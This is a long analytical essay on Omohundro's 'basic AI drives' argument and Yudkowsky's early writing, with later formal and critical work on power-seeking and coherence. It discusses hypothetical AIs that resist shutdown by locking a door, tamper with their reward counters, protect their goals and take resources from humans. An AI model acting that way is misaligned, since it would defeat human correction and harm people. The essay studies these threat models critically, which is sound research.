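Omohundro expects a robot whose utility is the number of chess games it wins to reject the shortcut of adding to its win counter, and to guard against it. This requires the robot's model of the world to represent chess and winning correctly, so that it predicts that adding to the counter would win it no more games. A robot whose utility is the counter's value takes the shortcut, because each robot maximizes its own utility function.

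He also explains how a robot might acquire the second function. Suppose people evolve a chess machine without giving it access to its internals. Its utility function might then come to reward a high number in the counter, because a sensor connects the counter to actual wins. If people later give the machine access to its internals, it will correctly see that it can do much better by changing the number directly. Omohundro uses this case to explain why humans are vulnerable to drugs that produce pleasure without the things that pleasure usually signals.

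This claim is about how the machine is produced, and it is close to the opposite of goal transfer, because evolution scores the machine on games won but produces one with a different goal. The way a robot is produced can therefore affect what it does by giving it a different utility function, but the inference from the function to the action stays the same. The robot whose goal is to raise a counter also has reason to protect itself, because it can't raise the counter while it is off.

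*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, a later paper on the same dangers, excludes the second kind of robot. In a note, it distinguishes its advanced AI, which has a utility function that assigns value to states of affairs, from current reinforcement learning agents, whose only goal is to maximize expected reward. According to the note, a reinforcement learning agent might take over its own reward signal, and might never become superintelligent because it doesn't model itself and so can't protect or improve its hardware. The self-protection argument fails for an agent that can't model itself, as it does for Deep Blue.

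### The same inference with a friendly goal

Yudkowsky had drawn similar conclusions in 2001 about a machine with a better goal. In *Creating Friendly AI*, self-preservation and self-improvement are both subgoals of Friendliness. The AI protects itself because it couldn't help anyone if it were destroyed.

He also calls selfishness an evolved trait. Natural selection made people care about themselves for their own sake, and he didn't expect an AI to do so unless someone gave it that goal. He uses this account of where human selfishness came from to warn against expecting human motives in a machine. It doesn't conflict with Omohundro's argument, since the chess robot protects itself only so that it can play chess.

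If the AI's goal is Friendliness instead of chess, the shutdown calculation can favor leaving the door unlocked, but only if the AI also has the right beliefs about its own flaws. Suppose the programmers have found a flaw, and the AI accepts their warning that leaving it on would do 200 units of harm. Doing nothing is then worth 0.5 × −200 = −100, and locking the door is worth 0.9 × −200 − 5 = −185, so the AI doesn't lock it. If it disbelieved them and expected to do 600 units of good, it would lock the door, as the chess robot does.

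The 2001 document also discusses a sceptic's possible objection that an AI asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about prime numbers, might destroy humanity to obtain material for more computers. In a causal goal system, the proof is only a subgoal of Friendliness. Killing everyone would defeat the AI's purpose in seeking the proof, so the plan would be a mistake by the AI's own standards. An AI with the proof as its supergoal would have no such reason to reject the plan. The example therefore supports both Yudkowsky's case for the right supergoal and Omohundro's warning about the wrong one. Both arguments rely on an AI that judges its plans by its goals.

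### A formal model of the argument

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned the argument about resources into theorems. Their universe consists of separate regions. At each step the agent divides its resources among the regions and acts in each one, and its actions may use up resources or produce more. Its utility is the sum of the values it gives to the final states of the regions. Of all the strategies that its resources allow, it takes one with the highest utility:

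A = argmax over feasible strategies *s* of U(*s*)

The theorems concern what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a *cheap lunch*, a plan that returns all the resources it uses in a region and yields extra. An example is making solar panels that generate more energy than their manufacture used. Suppose the agent doesn't care what happens in a region, and a cheap lunch there is compatible with one of its best strategies. The first theorem is that at least one best strategy will then draw resources from the region. The second is that every best strategy will do so if those resources let the agent achieve more elsewhere. The proof is that the agent loses nothing in the region by drawing on it, because it is indifferent to what happens there, and gains something elsewhere.

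In the third theorem, the agent does care about the region, but only up to a limit. Suppose the region's best and worst states differ by 10 in the agent's utility. If using the region's resources elsewhere would add more than 10, every best strategy still uses them.

They illustrate this with a toy "Bit Universe", in which the agent's goal is to set as many bits as possible to 1, with each region weighted separately. It can burn a bit for one unit of energy, which ruins that bit, and spend one unit to flip another. Suppose people live in a region that reads 1001 and want it to stay that way. They lose this pattern whether the agent gives their region no weight or a very high weight. With no weight, the agent will burn nearly all of the region, provided that enough bits elsewhere still need flipping. With a very high weight, it will burn bits elsewhere and turn 1001 into 1111.

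This model takes the utility function as an input and contains no training, evolution or programmer. "Best" refers to the agent's plan, so the theorems don't depend on the optimum claim. They do depend on an extreme form of run-time maximization. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that their agent is more or less omniscient and that real systems will have to approximate. They expect a sufficiently powerful approximate maximizer to take the same resources if it can work out how, but their model can't show when a limited agent would start to do so. Because the agent is outside the model's universe, the model can also represent the agent's death only crudely. It supports Omohundro's conclusion about resources much better than the one about self-protection.

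### Thorstad's objection

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that such theorems fall well short of predicting a catastrophe. He distinguishes two claims that people often confuse. *Goal Realization* is the claim that certain things, such as money or power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. *Goal Pursuit* is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. The habit robot shows how the first can be true without the second, since locking the door would help it win, but it doesn't do so.

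Thorstad mentions the premise that agents optimize their goals, says it may not be obvious, and sets it aside. His main objection is that agents have many goals. Money would help him achieve several of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Predicting a catastrophe requires the much stronger claim that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

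The bank example is compatible with maximizing utility. An agent can weigh the money against the harm and decide against robbery, just as the chess robot leaves the door alone when locking someone out lowers its utility by 300. Omohundro allows for this when he says that explicit goals can counteract the drives. Some of Thorstad's proposed remedies, such as capping the agent's utility, also leave it a maximizer. An agent that followed a moral rule no gain could outweigh would not be maximizing expected utility, so the derivation wouldn't apply to it.

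Thorstad also argues that the designers in the Bit Universe could give the human region a high weight, which would make the agent move resources into it. The example of 1001 is a partial answer, because a high weight protects people only if the agent values the states that they value. Benson-Tilsen and Soares believe that human preferences are too complicated for a powerful agent to satisfy by accident. Thorstad rightly replies that this claim may be important but that their theorems don't establish it.

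Thorstad makes a related objection to a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who count how many ways of assigning rewards to states favor keeping options open. Being off is a single state that leads nowhere else, so most assignments favor staying on. Thorstad imagines replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. By the same count, most assignments would favor entering Dreamland. A sophisticated agent might see that these states are similar and value them about equally, but then counting states is a poor guide to what it will do.

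The chess robot would get no utility from going to Dreamland, just as it would get none from being off, because counting sheep wins no games. Thorstad's objection therefore doesn't change the shutdown calculation for a robot with that utility function. The objection is much stronger against the claim that almost any advanced AI would behave the same way. Defending that claim requires an account of which goals designers, evolution or training are likely to produce, and the derivation of the drives doesn't contain one.

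## The claim that self-improvement turns any system into a utility maximizer

The derivations of the drives start from a system with a utility function, but Omohundro knew that many AI systems of his day didn't have one. He argued that a sufficiently capable system would acquire one by improving itself, whatever its original design. If he was right, the drives apply to many more systems than those programmed with a utility function.

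### Any design, provided it has a goal

In his Memphis talk, Omohundro said he didn't care what goal a system had. He also didn't care whether its builders used neural nets, production systems (programs made of if-then rules), theorem provers or genetic algorithms, because the same pressures would push almost all such systems toward one architecture.

These remarks are about systems that already pursue goals. Just before them, Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions "most likely to accomplish that goal". A neural network that plans its way to a charger fits this definition, but Robot B, which only turns toward the light, does not. "Any design" therefore includes systems built by any method, but only if they already perform a rough form of run-time maximization. Such a system may choose clumsily and have muddled goals, and Omohundro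 argues that it will correct both.

Omohundro argued at Stanford that any AI will want to improve itself, that a self-improving AI will want to be rational in the economist's sense because irrationality wastes its resources, and that a rational agent has a utility function.

### Circular preferences and bad bets

The second step relies on a theorem from economics. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the first version in 1944 for known probabilities, as in roulette. Later economists and statisticians extended it to cases like a horse race, where people must estimate the odds. These proofs begin with axioms that a rational agent should accept. Omohundro thought it would be hard to argue that an AI that had evolved in some complicated way would obey a particular list of axioms, so he reworked the proofs to show what an agent loses by violating them. A *vulnerability*, in his terms,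 is anything that uses up an agent's resources with no benefit from the agent's own perspective.

His simplest example is a person who prefers being in San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. This person will drive from Palo Alto to San Francisco, then to Berkeley, then back to Palo Alto. If each drive uses $5 of fuel, he ends up where he started with $15 less, and he still has a reason to set off again.

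No utility function fits these preferences. It would have to satisfy three inequalities:

U(San Francisco) > U(Palo Alto)

U(Berkeley) > U(San Francisco)

U(Palo Alto) > U(Berkeley)

Together they imply that U(Palo Alto) is greater than itself. An agent that assigns each city a number and ranks the cities by those numbers can't fall into this loop.

Bad bets are the other kind of vulnerability, and Omohundro considered them much more important because most real decisions involve uncertainty. In an invented example, an agent believes that each horse in a two-horse race has a 0.6 chance of winning. It therefore values a ticket that pays $100 if the first horse wins at $60, and values the same ticket on the second horse at $60 too. A bookmaker sells it both tickets for $55 each. He collects $110 and pays out $100 whichever horse wins, so the agent loses $10. If the agent had assigned probabilities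 of 0.6 and 0.4, it would have bought the first ticket and refused the second.

The theorem is that an agent with no such vulnerabilities must act as if it maximizes expected utility, for some utility function and some set of probabilities. Omohundro treats this as a limit that real systems approach. He says in Memphis that a self-improver will remove its irrationalities if doing so doesn't take too many resources. In the Foresight discussion, he says that a fully rational system would need to be able to rate any situation it might meet, including one that made it abandon its present concepts. He considers people unlikely to achieve this in practice.

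### The bird that fought its reflection

When Omohundro was younger, his family had a car with a shiny bumper. A male bird mistook its reflection in the bumper for a rival and flew at it. The bird kept this up for hours and came back every day for a month, but it gained no territory and produced no extra offspring.

Omohundro told this story in San Francisco to contrast evolution with self-improvement. If the bird's ancestors had lived among shiny bumpers, males that ignored their reflections would have had more young, and the habit would have died out. But natural selection acts only on situations that arise, so it can leave an animal with any number of irrationalities that its surroundings haven't yet exposed. At Stanford he said that "evolution only fixes the bugs that are currently being exploited", and he explained human irrationality in the same way.

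In Memphis he also applied the point to markets. A trader with circular preferences will attract people who profit from them, and the losses push the trader toward consistency. But a competitor, like a predator, puts pressure only on the weaknesses it has found. A self-improving AI can examine its own design, imagine a shiny bumper before it encounters one, and correct the rule that would make it attack.

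The example is good evidence of what Omohundro believed. He denies that evolution reaches an optimum, since he expects selection to leave faults in animals. He is confident that AIs will become rational because they can improve themselves after they are built. His argument starts from imperfect systems, so evidence that training produces such systems doesn't contradict it. The argument does depend on whether those systems can find their own faults and want to remove them.

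### From consistent choices to a stored function

The theorem only shows that a system without vulnerabilities behaves *as if* it had a utility function, which is also true of the tic-tac-toe program with its table of replies. Omohundro needed further arguments to show that a self-improving system would make its utility function explicit.

In "The Basic AI Drives", Omohundro grants that the builders of early systems may leave the goals "buried" in a complicated algorithm. But one of his arguments is that a system that can predict the effects of its actions will realize that its successors will modify themselves too, and that it should state its present goals clearly if those changes are to serve them. Otherwise, an agent that loves books might pick up the goal of burning them through a random error or an arsonist's suggestion.

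Suppose a delivery robot hurries when a parcel is urgent and slows down near children. Its program has no explicit rule for how much delay to accept to avoid a given risk; the tradeoff results from thousands of lines of steering code. Anyone who rewrote that code to make it run faster could easily change this tradeoff without noticing. If the robot intends to rewrite the code itself, and cares about both punctuality and children, it has a reason to work out the tradeoff first and record it.

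The other argument, from the Foresight discussion, is that storing preferences as a utility function takes few resources and makes circular preferences impossible. The function assigns each outcome a number, and a ranking by number can't contain a loop, so the system doesn't have to search for loops one at a time.

Yudkowsky described a similar path in his blog post *What I Think, If Not Why*, in a passage reproduced in *Why would an AI try to figure out its goals?*, an online discussion of both men's claims. He pictures an AI that at first improves itself haphazardly, making changes that are improvements overall but may let its values drift. Once it is smart enough to guarantee that a change is safe, its values are frozen. On this account, the goals it finally protects may differ from the ones it started with.

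### What the argument leaves open

Omohundro's convergence argument is a production claim because it is about how an agent comes to have an explicit utility function. The agent gets one through its own series of choices, comparing possible successors by its present goals, as Yudkowsky's 2001 design does. Nobody outside the agent needs to score anything, so the argument contains neither the optimum claim nor the goal-transfer claim about training. It does include something similar to goal transfer between versions, because each version tries to build a successor that shares its goals.

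The argument does not determine what a system's first goals will be. In the longer paper behind the San Francisco talk, Omohundro writes that the preferences of self-improving systems "will depend on their origins", though the systems will act on them in predictable ways. The breeder's robot that wants to capture pieces, for example, would become more consistent and more careful in capturing them.

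An AI whose early goals conflict could end up with quite different utility functions, depending on how it resolves the conflict. The driver in California can escape his loop by giving up any one of his three preferences. If he gives up preferring Palo Alto to Berkeley, Berkeley comes first and Palo Alto last. If he gives up preferring Berkeley to San Francisco, San Francisco comes first, and if he gives up preferring San Francisco to Palo Alto, Palo Alto comes first. Each change removes the vulnerability, and the theorem gives no reason to choose one over another.

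This may be why Omohundro recommended building in the utility function from the start. He warned the Foresight audience that if people didn't choose it, the systems would choose it themselves, "and we don't get to say what it is".

In San Francisco he made a separate claim about how these systems are produced, telling his audience that "we have an opportunity to build these systems with whatever preferences we like". This is a strong claim, since it implies that builders can put a chosen goal into a machine. He qualified it at once by comparing the situation to stories about genies, who grant exactly what people ask for, which may not be what they want. He was worried about how the goal is worded, and he didn't address whether a training process would install the goal as worded. The convergence argument doesn't depend on builders being able to choose a system's goals, because a system that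 got its goals by accident would have the same reason to clarify and protect them.

### Whether a system would want the repair

*Why would an AI try to figure out its goals?* opens by doubting the first step. Suppose programmers build an AI from shallow insights, and it happens to make intelligent decisions that people can describe as serving certain goals. Its author sees no particular reason for such a program to stabilize those goals, and suspects that people expect it to only because they themselves talk about finding out what they really want. Another participant in the discussion asks why IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, would care about protecting its skill at the game if someone gave it general intelligence.

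One reply in the discussion is that an agent, by definition, steers the future toward its goals, so it will also steer its own later design, which is a part of the future it can easily control. This holds for systems that fit the definition, and Omohundro's definition in Memphis is much the same. But it gives no reason to expect people to build such systems, and a critic in the discussion compares the whole argument to "P implies P". The comparison is a little unfair to Omohundro, who starts with inconsistent goal-seekers and ends with consistent ones, but it is a fair criticism of the phrase "any AI", unless the phrase means any AI that already chooses actions for their predicted results.

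The discussion also reveals a gap in the argument for an explicit utility function. An agent can build a successor with similar goals without spelling those goals out, much as someone can write down a composite number without knowing its factors. The participant who gave the definition accepts that the goals need only be similar and that nobody has to specify them explicitly. If the delivery robot replaced only its battery software and left its steering code alone, its successor would keep the old balance between speed and caution even though nobody had written that balance down. Omohundro's argument for writing goals down is strongest when the system plans to rewrite the code that contains them.

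The legal scholar Peter Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, rejects the first step even for AIs that maximize their objectives. Omohundro's own warning about bad changes gives one reason an AI might hesitate. Suppose the chess robot expects 600 wins without a rewrite and 720 with one, but the rewrite might corrupt its goal and leave it with no wins. If the chance of corruption is 10%, the rewrite yields an expected 0.9 × 720 = 648 wins, so the robot goes ahead. At 20%, it yields 576, so the robot declines. The robot breaks even when the chance of corruption is one in six. An AI's willingness to improve itself therefore depends on how well it can check its changes as well as how much it would gain.

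### Whether consistency predicts anything

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, starts from the standard claim that an agent that departs from expected utility theory must be following a *dominated strategy*. This means that some other strategy never does worse and, in at least one situation, certainly does better. Shah's objection is to what people infer from this. As with Robot B, one can write a utility function that fits any behavior at all:

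U(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the agent would take action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise

A robot that only twitches scores 1 on this utility function with every twitch, so it wastes nothing by the function's standard. A proof that an AI will maximize expected utility therefore can't by itself show that the AI will resist being switched off.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, illustrates the problem using the example of a traveler who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. An observer who thought the traveler cared only about being in one city or the other would call this a waste, but people often want to visit Paris and come back. The driver in Omohundro's loop might also enjoy the drive. Omohundro's definition of a vulnerability allows for this, since it requires waste from the agent's own perspective. An observer must therefore already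 know something about what the agent wants to be able to identify a vulnerability.

In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Grace restates Shah's argument and grants that it is technically sound, but argues that it misses an important connection. Grace proposes that consistency depends on what is going on inside an agent as well as on what it does. In one example, an assistant program offers to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then agrees to upgrade to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user ends up paying $6 a week for less than the $5 membership offered.

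An observer could describe the program as wanting exactly this sequence, or as wanting gym fees with a larger sum of prime factors. But if the program really prefers better memberships and more money, and weighs them differently each time it compares them, it is giving away money for nothing by its own standards and has a reason to change. Grace expects the repaired program to weigh memberships and money more consistently, since starting to care about prime factors would be a strange way to fix the problem. A program that stops working against itself will also pursue its goals more effectively. She concludes that inconsistency creates some pressure toward goal-directed behavior, even though logic alone doesn't rule out any behavior.

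This is a good defense of a weaker claim than Omohundro's. Grace doesn't know how strong the pressure is, and she points out that humans have remained inconsistent over hundreds of thousands of years. She says the arguments don't obviously apply to a creature like Robot B, which has nothing like preferences beyond its tendencies to behave in certain ways. In a note, she also doubts that a truly inconsistent creature should always want to reform. The driver approves of every leg of his journey, so he can object to the whole trip only if he cares more about saving fuel than about the three preferences that keep him moving. Omohundro relies on resources being useful for almost any goal, but the driver also has to give that usefulness enough weight to override those preferences.

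Grace also lists routes that don't depend on the agent wanting to change. Its makers may correct it because its mistakes cost them money, or more consistent rivals may outcompete it. These routes would extend the argument to systems that can't examine themselves, but they need premises about makers and markets. They also face the limit that Omohundro saw in evolution, because makers and rivals will mostly act on the mistakes they discover.

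### Avoiding losses without a single utility function

Other critics question whether an agent needs a single utility function to avoid waste. The Alignment Forum's *Coherence Arguments* page lists one such post, "There are no coherence theorems", by the philosopher Elliott Thornley and a co-author. The requirement most open to challenge is that an agent must be able to compare all possible outcomes. Omohundro defended it to his Foresight audience on the grounds that the agent may someday have to choose between any two of them. But an agent can choose between two outcomes without ranking them, for instance by tossing a coin.

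Suppose an agent likes dogs and diamonds but has no exchange rate between them. It prefers a large diamond to a small one, but it ranks neither diamond above or below a dog. If it swaps the large diamond for a dog, and then the dog for the small diamond, it ends up with something worse than it started with. It can prevent this by never accepting anything worse than something it has already given up. After giving up the large diamond, it would refuse the small one and keep the dog.

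This agent avoids the loss, yet no utility function describes its attitudes. If having no preference meant equal utility, the dog would need the same utility as both diamonds, whose utilities differ. An observer could still use Shah's method to fit a function to the agent's choices, with the dog at the top. A copy that started with a dog and swapped it for a small diamond would need a different function. Omohundro could answer that a single ranking is easy to store and pass on to successors. But the agent already avoids the loss that the ranking was supposed to prevent, so it has much less reason to adopt one.

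*Contra “Strong Coherence”* reaches a similar conclusion from an account of how minds acquire values. It describes values as context-dependent influences on decisions, which reinforcement strengthens or weakens. An agent with such values could learn to make sensible plans that don't give up dogs or diamonds it could have had, without applying one utility function in every context. The objection depends on that account of values, which is itself a production claim.

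Some of Omohundro's drives depend more than others on the agent having a single utility function. Suppose an agent values both dogs and diamonds but has no exchange rate between them. If being switched off would mean fewer of both, and locking the door would prevent that without reducing either, the agent has a reason to lock the door. The argument for goal preservation is weaker. If someone offers to rewrite the agent to pursue only diamonds, it may predict a future with more diamonds and fewer dogs. It ranks that future neither above nor below the one it expects now, so it might allow the rewrite.

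## What the texts say about evolution and selection as sources of goals

In Omohundro's argument, a machine's first goals can come from anywhere, but people got theirs from natural selection. Yudkowsky discussed natural selection throughout the period, usually to warn readers against expecting human motives in a machine. He also wrote a good deal about whether the product of a selection process will want what the process selects for.

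### The blob and the adding machine

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky describes a one-celled blob in a primordial sea. It works best at 80 degrees Fahrenheit but can't do anything to stay at that temperature. Then a random mutation makes its membrane jerk in rhythm, so it swims, though in no particular direction. Swimming uses energy, but it carries the blob away from other blobs and into water with more food. Its descendants soon outnumber the blobs that stay put.

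Yudkowsky says the swimming blob has no goal, because it can't stop or steer, even to avoid a volcanic vent. He thinks goal-oriented behavior has to vary with circumstances and lead to the same state of the world from different starting points. A later mutation brings the blob closer to this by making it change direction when the water is hotter than 83 degrees. Over many generations that threshold falls to 81, and a matching reflex against cold appears, with a threshold that rises from 72 to 79. The blob now keeps itself near 80 degrees like a thermostat, although nothing inside it represents that temperature.

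He then imagines a mathematical universe in which the equivalent of a blob is an adding machine that crawls from number to number. It adds 5 to 62, 4 to 63 and 2 to 65. Each total is 67, so an observer might guess that the machine wants 67 and subtracts to find out how much to add. This guess correctly predicts that it will add 3 to 64. But when the machine reaches 61, it adds 8 and gets 69.

The machine makes this mistake because of how its ancestors evolved. Reaching 67 helped these machines reproduce, and a random crawler happened to acquire the reflex of adding 4 to 63. Its descendants acquired separate reflexes for 60, 62, 64, 65 and 66, but not yet the right one for 61. Yudkowsky quotes the anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides, who wrote in 1992 that organisms are "best viewed as adaptation-executers rather than fitness-maximizers". An *adaptation-executer*,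 like Omohundro's bird at the shiny bumper, runs the habits that selection left in it, whereas a fitness-maximizer would work out which action leads to the most descendants.

The difference also matters if the best number changes from 67 to 68. A machine that stored 67 and subtracted would need only one mutation, to the stored number, to be right everywhere, while the machine with six correct reflexes would need six. Yudkowsky points out that this advantage doesn't help the subtracting design evolve, because genes can't plan ahead.

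Both strong production claims fail for this machine, because it lacks the best possible reflexes and doesn't want 67. With the missing reflex, it would have a perfect record on every number from 60 to 66, but it still wouldn't want anything. However, Yudkowsky writes that looking at an organism piece by piece becomes more necessary "the less evolved the organism", which implies that long selection makes organisms easier to treat as wholes.

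Yudkowsky explains human retaliation as an evolved instinct. People who hit back are less likely to be targets later, but someone clenching their fists isn't calculating this. The instinct evolved long before general intelligence, and parts of a complex procedure can be useful before the rest exists. He thinks that if genes could store knowledge as statements, the first would be "Punching back is good", because it is simpler than any version that includes the reason. Selection would then keep the conclusion without the reasoning.

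### Breeding an AI on chess results

In the document's section on directed evolution, Yudkowsky applies this thinking to AI. He imagines people copying an AI many times, mutating the copies blindly and selecting the best chess players. He expects this process to remove anything that isn't immediately useful for chess. Nobody checks in advance what a mutation will break, and if it breaks something chess doesn't require, the only visible effect may be a more efficient player.

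He argues against the assumption that any evolved AI will have a survival instinct and a desire to reproduce. The chess AI would evolve an instinct for preserving pawns, because its opponents threaten them, but not one for preserving its memory-access system, because nothing in the tournament attacks its code directly. A desire to reproduce would be useless, since an AI can reproduce only by winning. He writes that under blind mutation "any set of supergoals will collapse into the simplest and most efficient ...", which here is to win at chess.

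An invented example shows how the collapse could happen. One version of the AI wants to reproduce, and before each game it works out that it must win to do so. Another wants only to win. They play the same moves, but the extra step takes a little thinking time, so the version that wants to reproduce leaves 49 copies for every 51 the other leaves. If they start in equal numbers, the simpler version outnumbers the other by about 1.5 to 1 after ten rounds and about 55 to 1 after a hundred.

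The same process removes any sensitivity to context that the tests don't reward. Suppose the original AI wanted to win because its programmers enjoyed the games, and would have stopped playing if one of them fell ill. Nobody falls ill in the tournament, so a mutation that destroys this concern doesn't make the AI lose any more games. Even if the concern used no thinking time, random mutations could gradually destroy it because selection would never remove them.

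A bred AI that really had winning as its supergoal and knew about its off switch would have the same reason as Omohundro's chess robot to protect itself, even without a survival instinct.

### Whether this is a claim about goal transfer

Taken literally, the sentence about collapsing supergoals means that the tournament's criterion, winning at chess, becomes the AI's own goal. The claim applies only if the mutations are blind, winning is the only way to reproduce, and the process runs for long enough. Yudkowsky says that the words "blind" and "eventually" don't go together. Directed evolution is necessarily blind at the beginning, but he doesn't expect it to stay blind, presumably because the AIs become intelligent enough to examine the mutations.

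The goal also transfers only from the tournament's score. A biologist would instead say that selection favors reproduction. Under that description, the example shows the reverse of goal transfer, because selection removes any desire to reproduce that the AI started with.

The passage makes only a small part of the optimum claim. Yudkowsky uses "simplest and most efficient" to describe the AI's supergoals, and he assumes that selection will eventually find the most economical goal that produces winning play. He doesn't say that the AI will play the best possible chess. His assumption is easier to believe than the claim that selection will find the best possible player, because a single damaging mutation can remove an unnecessary step, whereas better play may require machinery that doesn't exist yet.

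Even the goal-transfer claim is less secure than the quotation suggests. An AI that wants to win, one that wants a high number in its win counter, and one with many good chess habits might all get the same results in the tournament. Yudkowsky doesn't argue that wanting to win is the simplest of these. In the next sentence he describes the end result as "a simple instinct for winning chess games". He contrasts instinct with reasoning when he discusses retaliation, so this phrase may describe something closer to a set of habits than to a goal the AI uses to plan.

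Just before this, he considers running the tournament with enormous computing power, such as 10²⁵ operations per second. He writes that it might produce a superintelligence, which would probably not be Friendly, and adds, "I don't know what it would be." If he had been confident that the tournament would give the AI its own objective, he could have answered that it would be a machine whose goal is to win at chess. He may have meant only that nobody could foresee what such a machine would do. But his uncertainty makes more sense if selection on chess games shapes how an AI plays chess without determining how it behaves elsewhere, much as selection for reaching 67 doesn't determine what the adding machine will do at a number its ancestors never encountered.

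The two stories also have different starting points. The chess AI may already have explicit supergoals, which selection only has to simplify. The adding machine descends from a random crawler that has reflexes but no goals, so selection would have to create both a goal and the means to pursue it. The first change is much more plausible than the second, so the chess passage is weak evidence that Yudkowsky expected selection in general to produce agents that want what it selects for.

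### A method he did not plan to use

Yudkowsky thought that breeding was an inefficient way to improve an AI, except when the AI was too young to do better. He imagined an AI with 1,000 units of computing power that needs 10 units to test each change. It could put 990 units of thought into one change, put 90 into each of ten, or test a hundred mutations without thinking about any of them. He expected a mature AI to use directed evolution, at most, for something as small as a sorting routine.

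He nevertheless considers how one might breed AIs without losing their Friendliness, in case someone tried it. The tournament has to test for any feature it is meant to preserve, so preserving sensitivity to context requires testing the AIs in different contexts. He doubts that any set of tests could be as varied as the real world, so blind evolution would always erase this sensitivity eventually. But if the AIs started with a detailed picture of Friendliness and faced a decent range of situations, any simple mutation of the Friendliness system might cause them to fail at least one test. The breeders could also exclude the goal system from mutation.

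He then supposes that his opponents are right and that AIs can become smarter than people only through breeding. In that case, a mature Friendly AI organizes the tournament itself. It makes a hundred copies of itself. The copies compete because they expect the contest to produce more effective Friendly AIs, and they screen out mutations that would damage Friendliness. Such a community, he writes, "should have enough self-awareness to smash evolution flat". Selection alone would wear away the AIs' goals, which survive in this scenario because the AIs choose to protect them, as Omohundro's chess robot does.

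Yudkowsky describes humans as the product of *unopposed* evolution, since they didn't start with a Friendly goal system and couldn't inspect their own source code. Yet the species still occasionally produces a genuine altruist. He considers theories that reduce all altruism to selfishness bad psychology, and warns that anyone who breeds an AI based on such a theory will almost certainly fail badly.

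His practical advice was "Don't use evolution". He couldn't think of any way to make undirected evolution acceptably safe. Directed evolution might work with many precautions, but would still be substantially less safe than an AI that improved itself deliberately. The Singularity Institute had no plans to use evolution, and he saw no reason to defend projects that did. He worried about those projects because evolution was popular among academics, and an evolutionary project might have ten times the money and hardware of its nearest rival.

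The Friendly AI design therefore doesn't rely on selection to give a machine the right goals. If an experiment showed that selecting for one outcome produces a machine that pursues another, Yudkowsky could cite it in support of his advice.

### Evolution and human desires

In 2001 the example of an adaptation-executer was a number-adding toy. In a blog post of 11 November 2007, Yudkowsky used the term, which he took from Tooby and Cosmides, to explain why people eat too much. A liking for sugar and fat once led people to scarce calories, and those who had it left more children. Where food is plentiful, the same liking can make people fat and less likely to have children. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*, if taste buds were trying to maximize fitness, a person with too many calories and too few micronutrients might begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful.

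The post also compares evolution with human design. A screwdriver exists because somebody imagined turning a screw, but that intention is only in the designer's mind, so a Phillips screwdriver won't reshape itself to fit a flat-head screw. Taste buds have no designer and exist because a long line of ancestors who liked sugar reproduced. For designed and evolved things alike, the reason a thing exists is separate from what it does now.

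One commenter objected that calling organisms adaptation-executers is like calling Deep Blue an instruction-executer. Deep Blue maximizes the value of its chess positions by executing instructions, and the commenter argued that organisms likewise maximize the fitness they expect, failing only when their expectations are wrong. Others replied that Deep Blue actually evaluates its positions, whereas people don't choose by evaluating their fitness, and many deliberately have no children. The commenter's description can be stretched to fit those people too, but then, like a utility function fitted to Robot B, it doesn't help predict anything new.

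In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky explains how human desires came to differ from what evolution selects for. Evolution favors genes only by how many copies they leave, but he writes that this focus "was not faithfully transmitted" to human brains. People want food, sex, status, music and knowledge, which he calls "a thousand shards of desire", and they invented contraception.

The explanation begins with an animal eating sweet fruit in autumn, which helps it store fat, survive the winter, mate in spring and have young in summer. Early animals couldn't reason about such distant consequences, so those whose brains rewarded them for eating sugar left more young. The reward came within seconds, and the animal only had to learn where to find more fruit.

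Human ancestors later evolved brains that could plan, and they used their plans to get what already felt rewarding. A human engineer might have rebuilt the whole system at that point, giving the brain one goal, reproduction, and turning the old rewards into factual knowledge, such as the fact that eating fatty food usually helps an organism reproduce. If that stopped being true, the organism would stop eating fatty food. Yudkowsky thinks such a mind is possible in principle. But evolution can't redesign a brain in one step, and adding planning to the existing rewards was much simpler.

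Reproductive success would also have been a very difficult goal to write into an early brain. It depends on the spread of genetic variants within a breeding population, so a sister counts as half related even though all humans share most of their genes. Humans have had the concept of natural selection for less than two centuries. Yudkowsky argues that an agent trying to maximize its fitness without detailed knowledge of what leads to reproduction would fail badly.

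This is his clearest rejection of goal transfer during the period. He describes a process with a single criterion that produced creatures who want many other things. Those creatures still plan, at least some of the time. A person who drives to a shop for chocolate chooses actions by their predicted results, although the desire for chocolate is an evolved reward that may no longer help reproduction. A process can therefore fail to pass on its goal and still produce something that plans, although human planning falls well short of strict expected-utility maximization.

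In the post, Yudkowsky doesn't rule out goal transfer in the very long run. He writes that another billion years of natural selection might turn people into true fitness-maximizers, and he is glad that this hasn't happened. He compares the possibility with a novel about an intelligent species that became obsessed with outbreeding one another. With "maybe" in this passage and "eventually" in the chess passage, he treats goal transfer as something that selection might approach if it continued long enough.

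Differences between the chess AI and human evolution also help explain why Yudkowsky predicts different results for them. The chess AI may begin with a goal of winning, which its tournament rewards directly after every game. Early brains couldn't represent reproductive success, and eating an apple might take most of a year to affect reproduction. Yudkowsky doesn't make this comparison, but it is consistent with both texts. It also limits what the human case can prove about AI, because his explanation relies partly on evolution being unable to redesign brains and on early brains being very limited. Other selection processes may not have the same problems. Later authors have often used human evolution as a warning about how AI training might go wrong, and they need to show that training is similar in the relevant ways.

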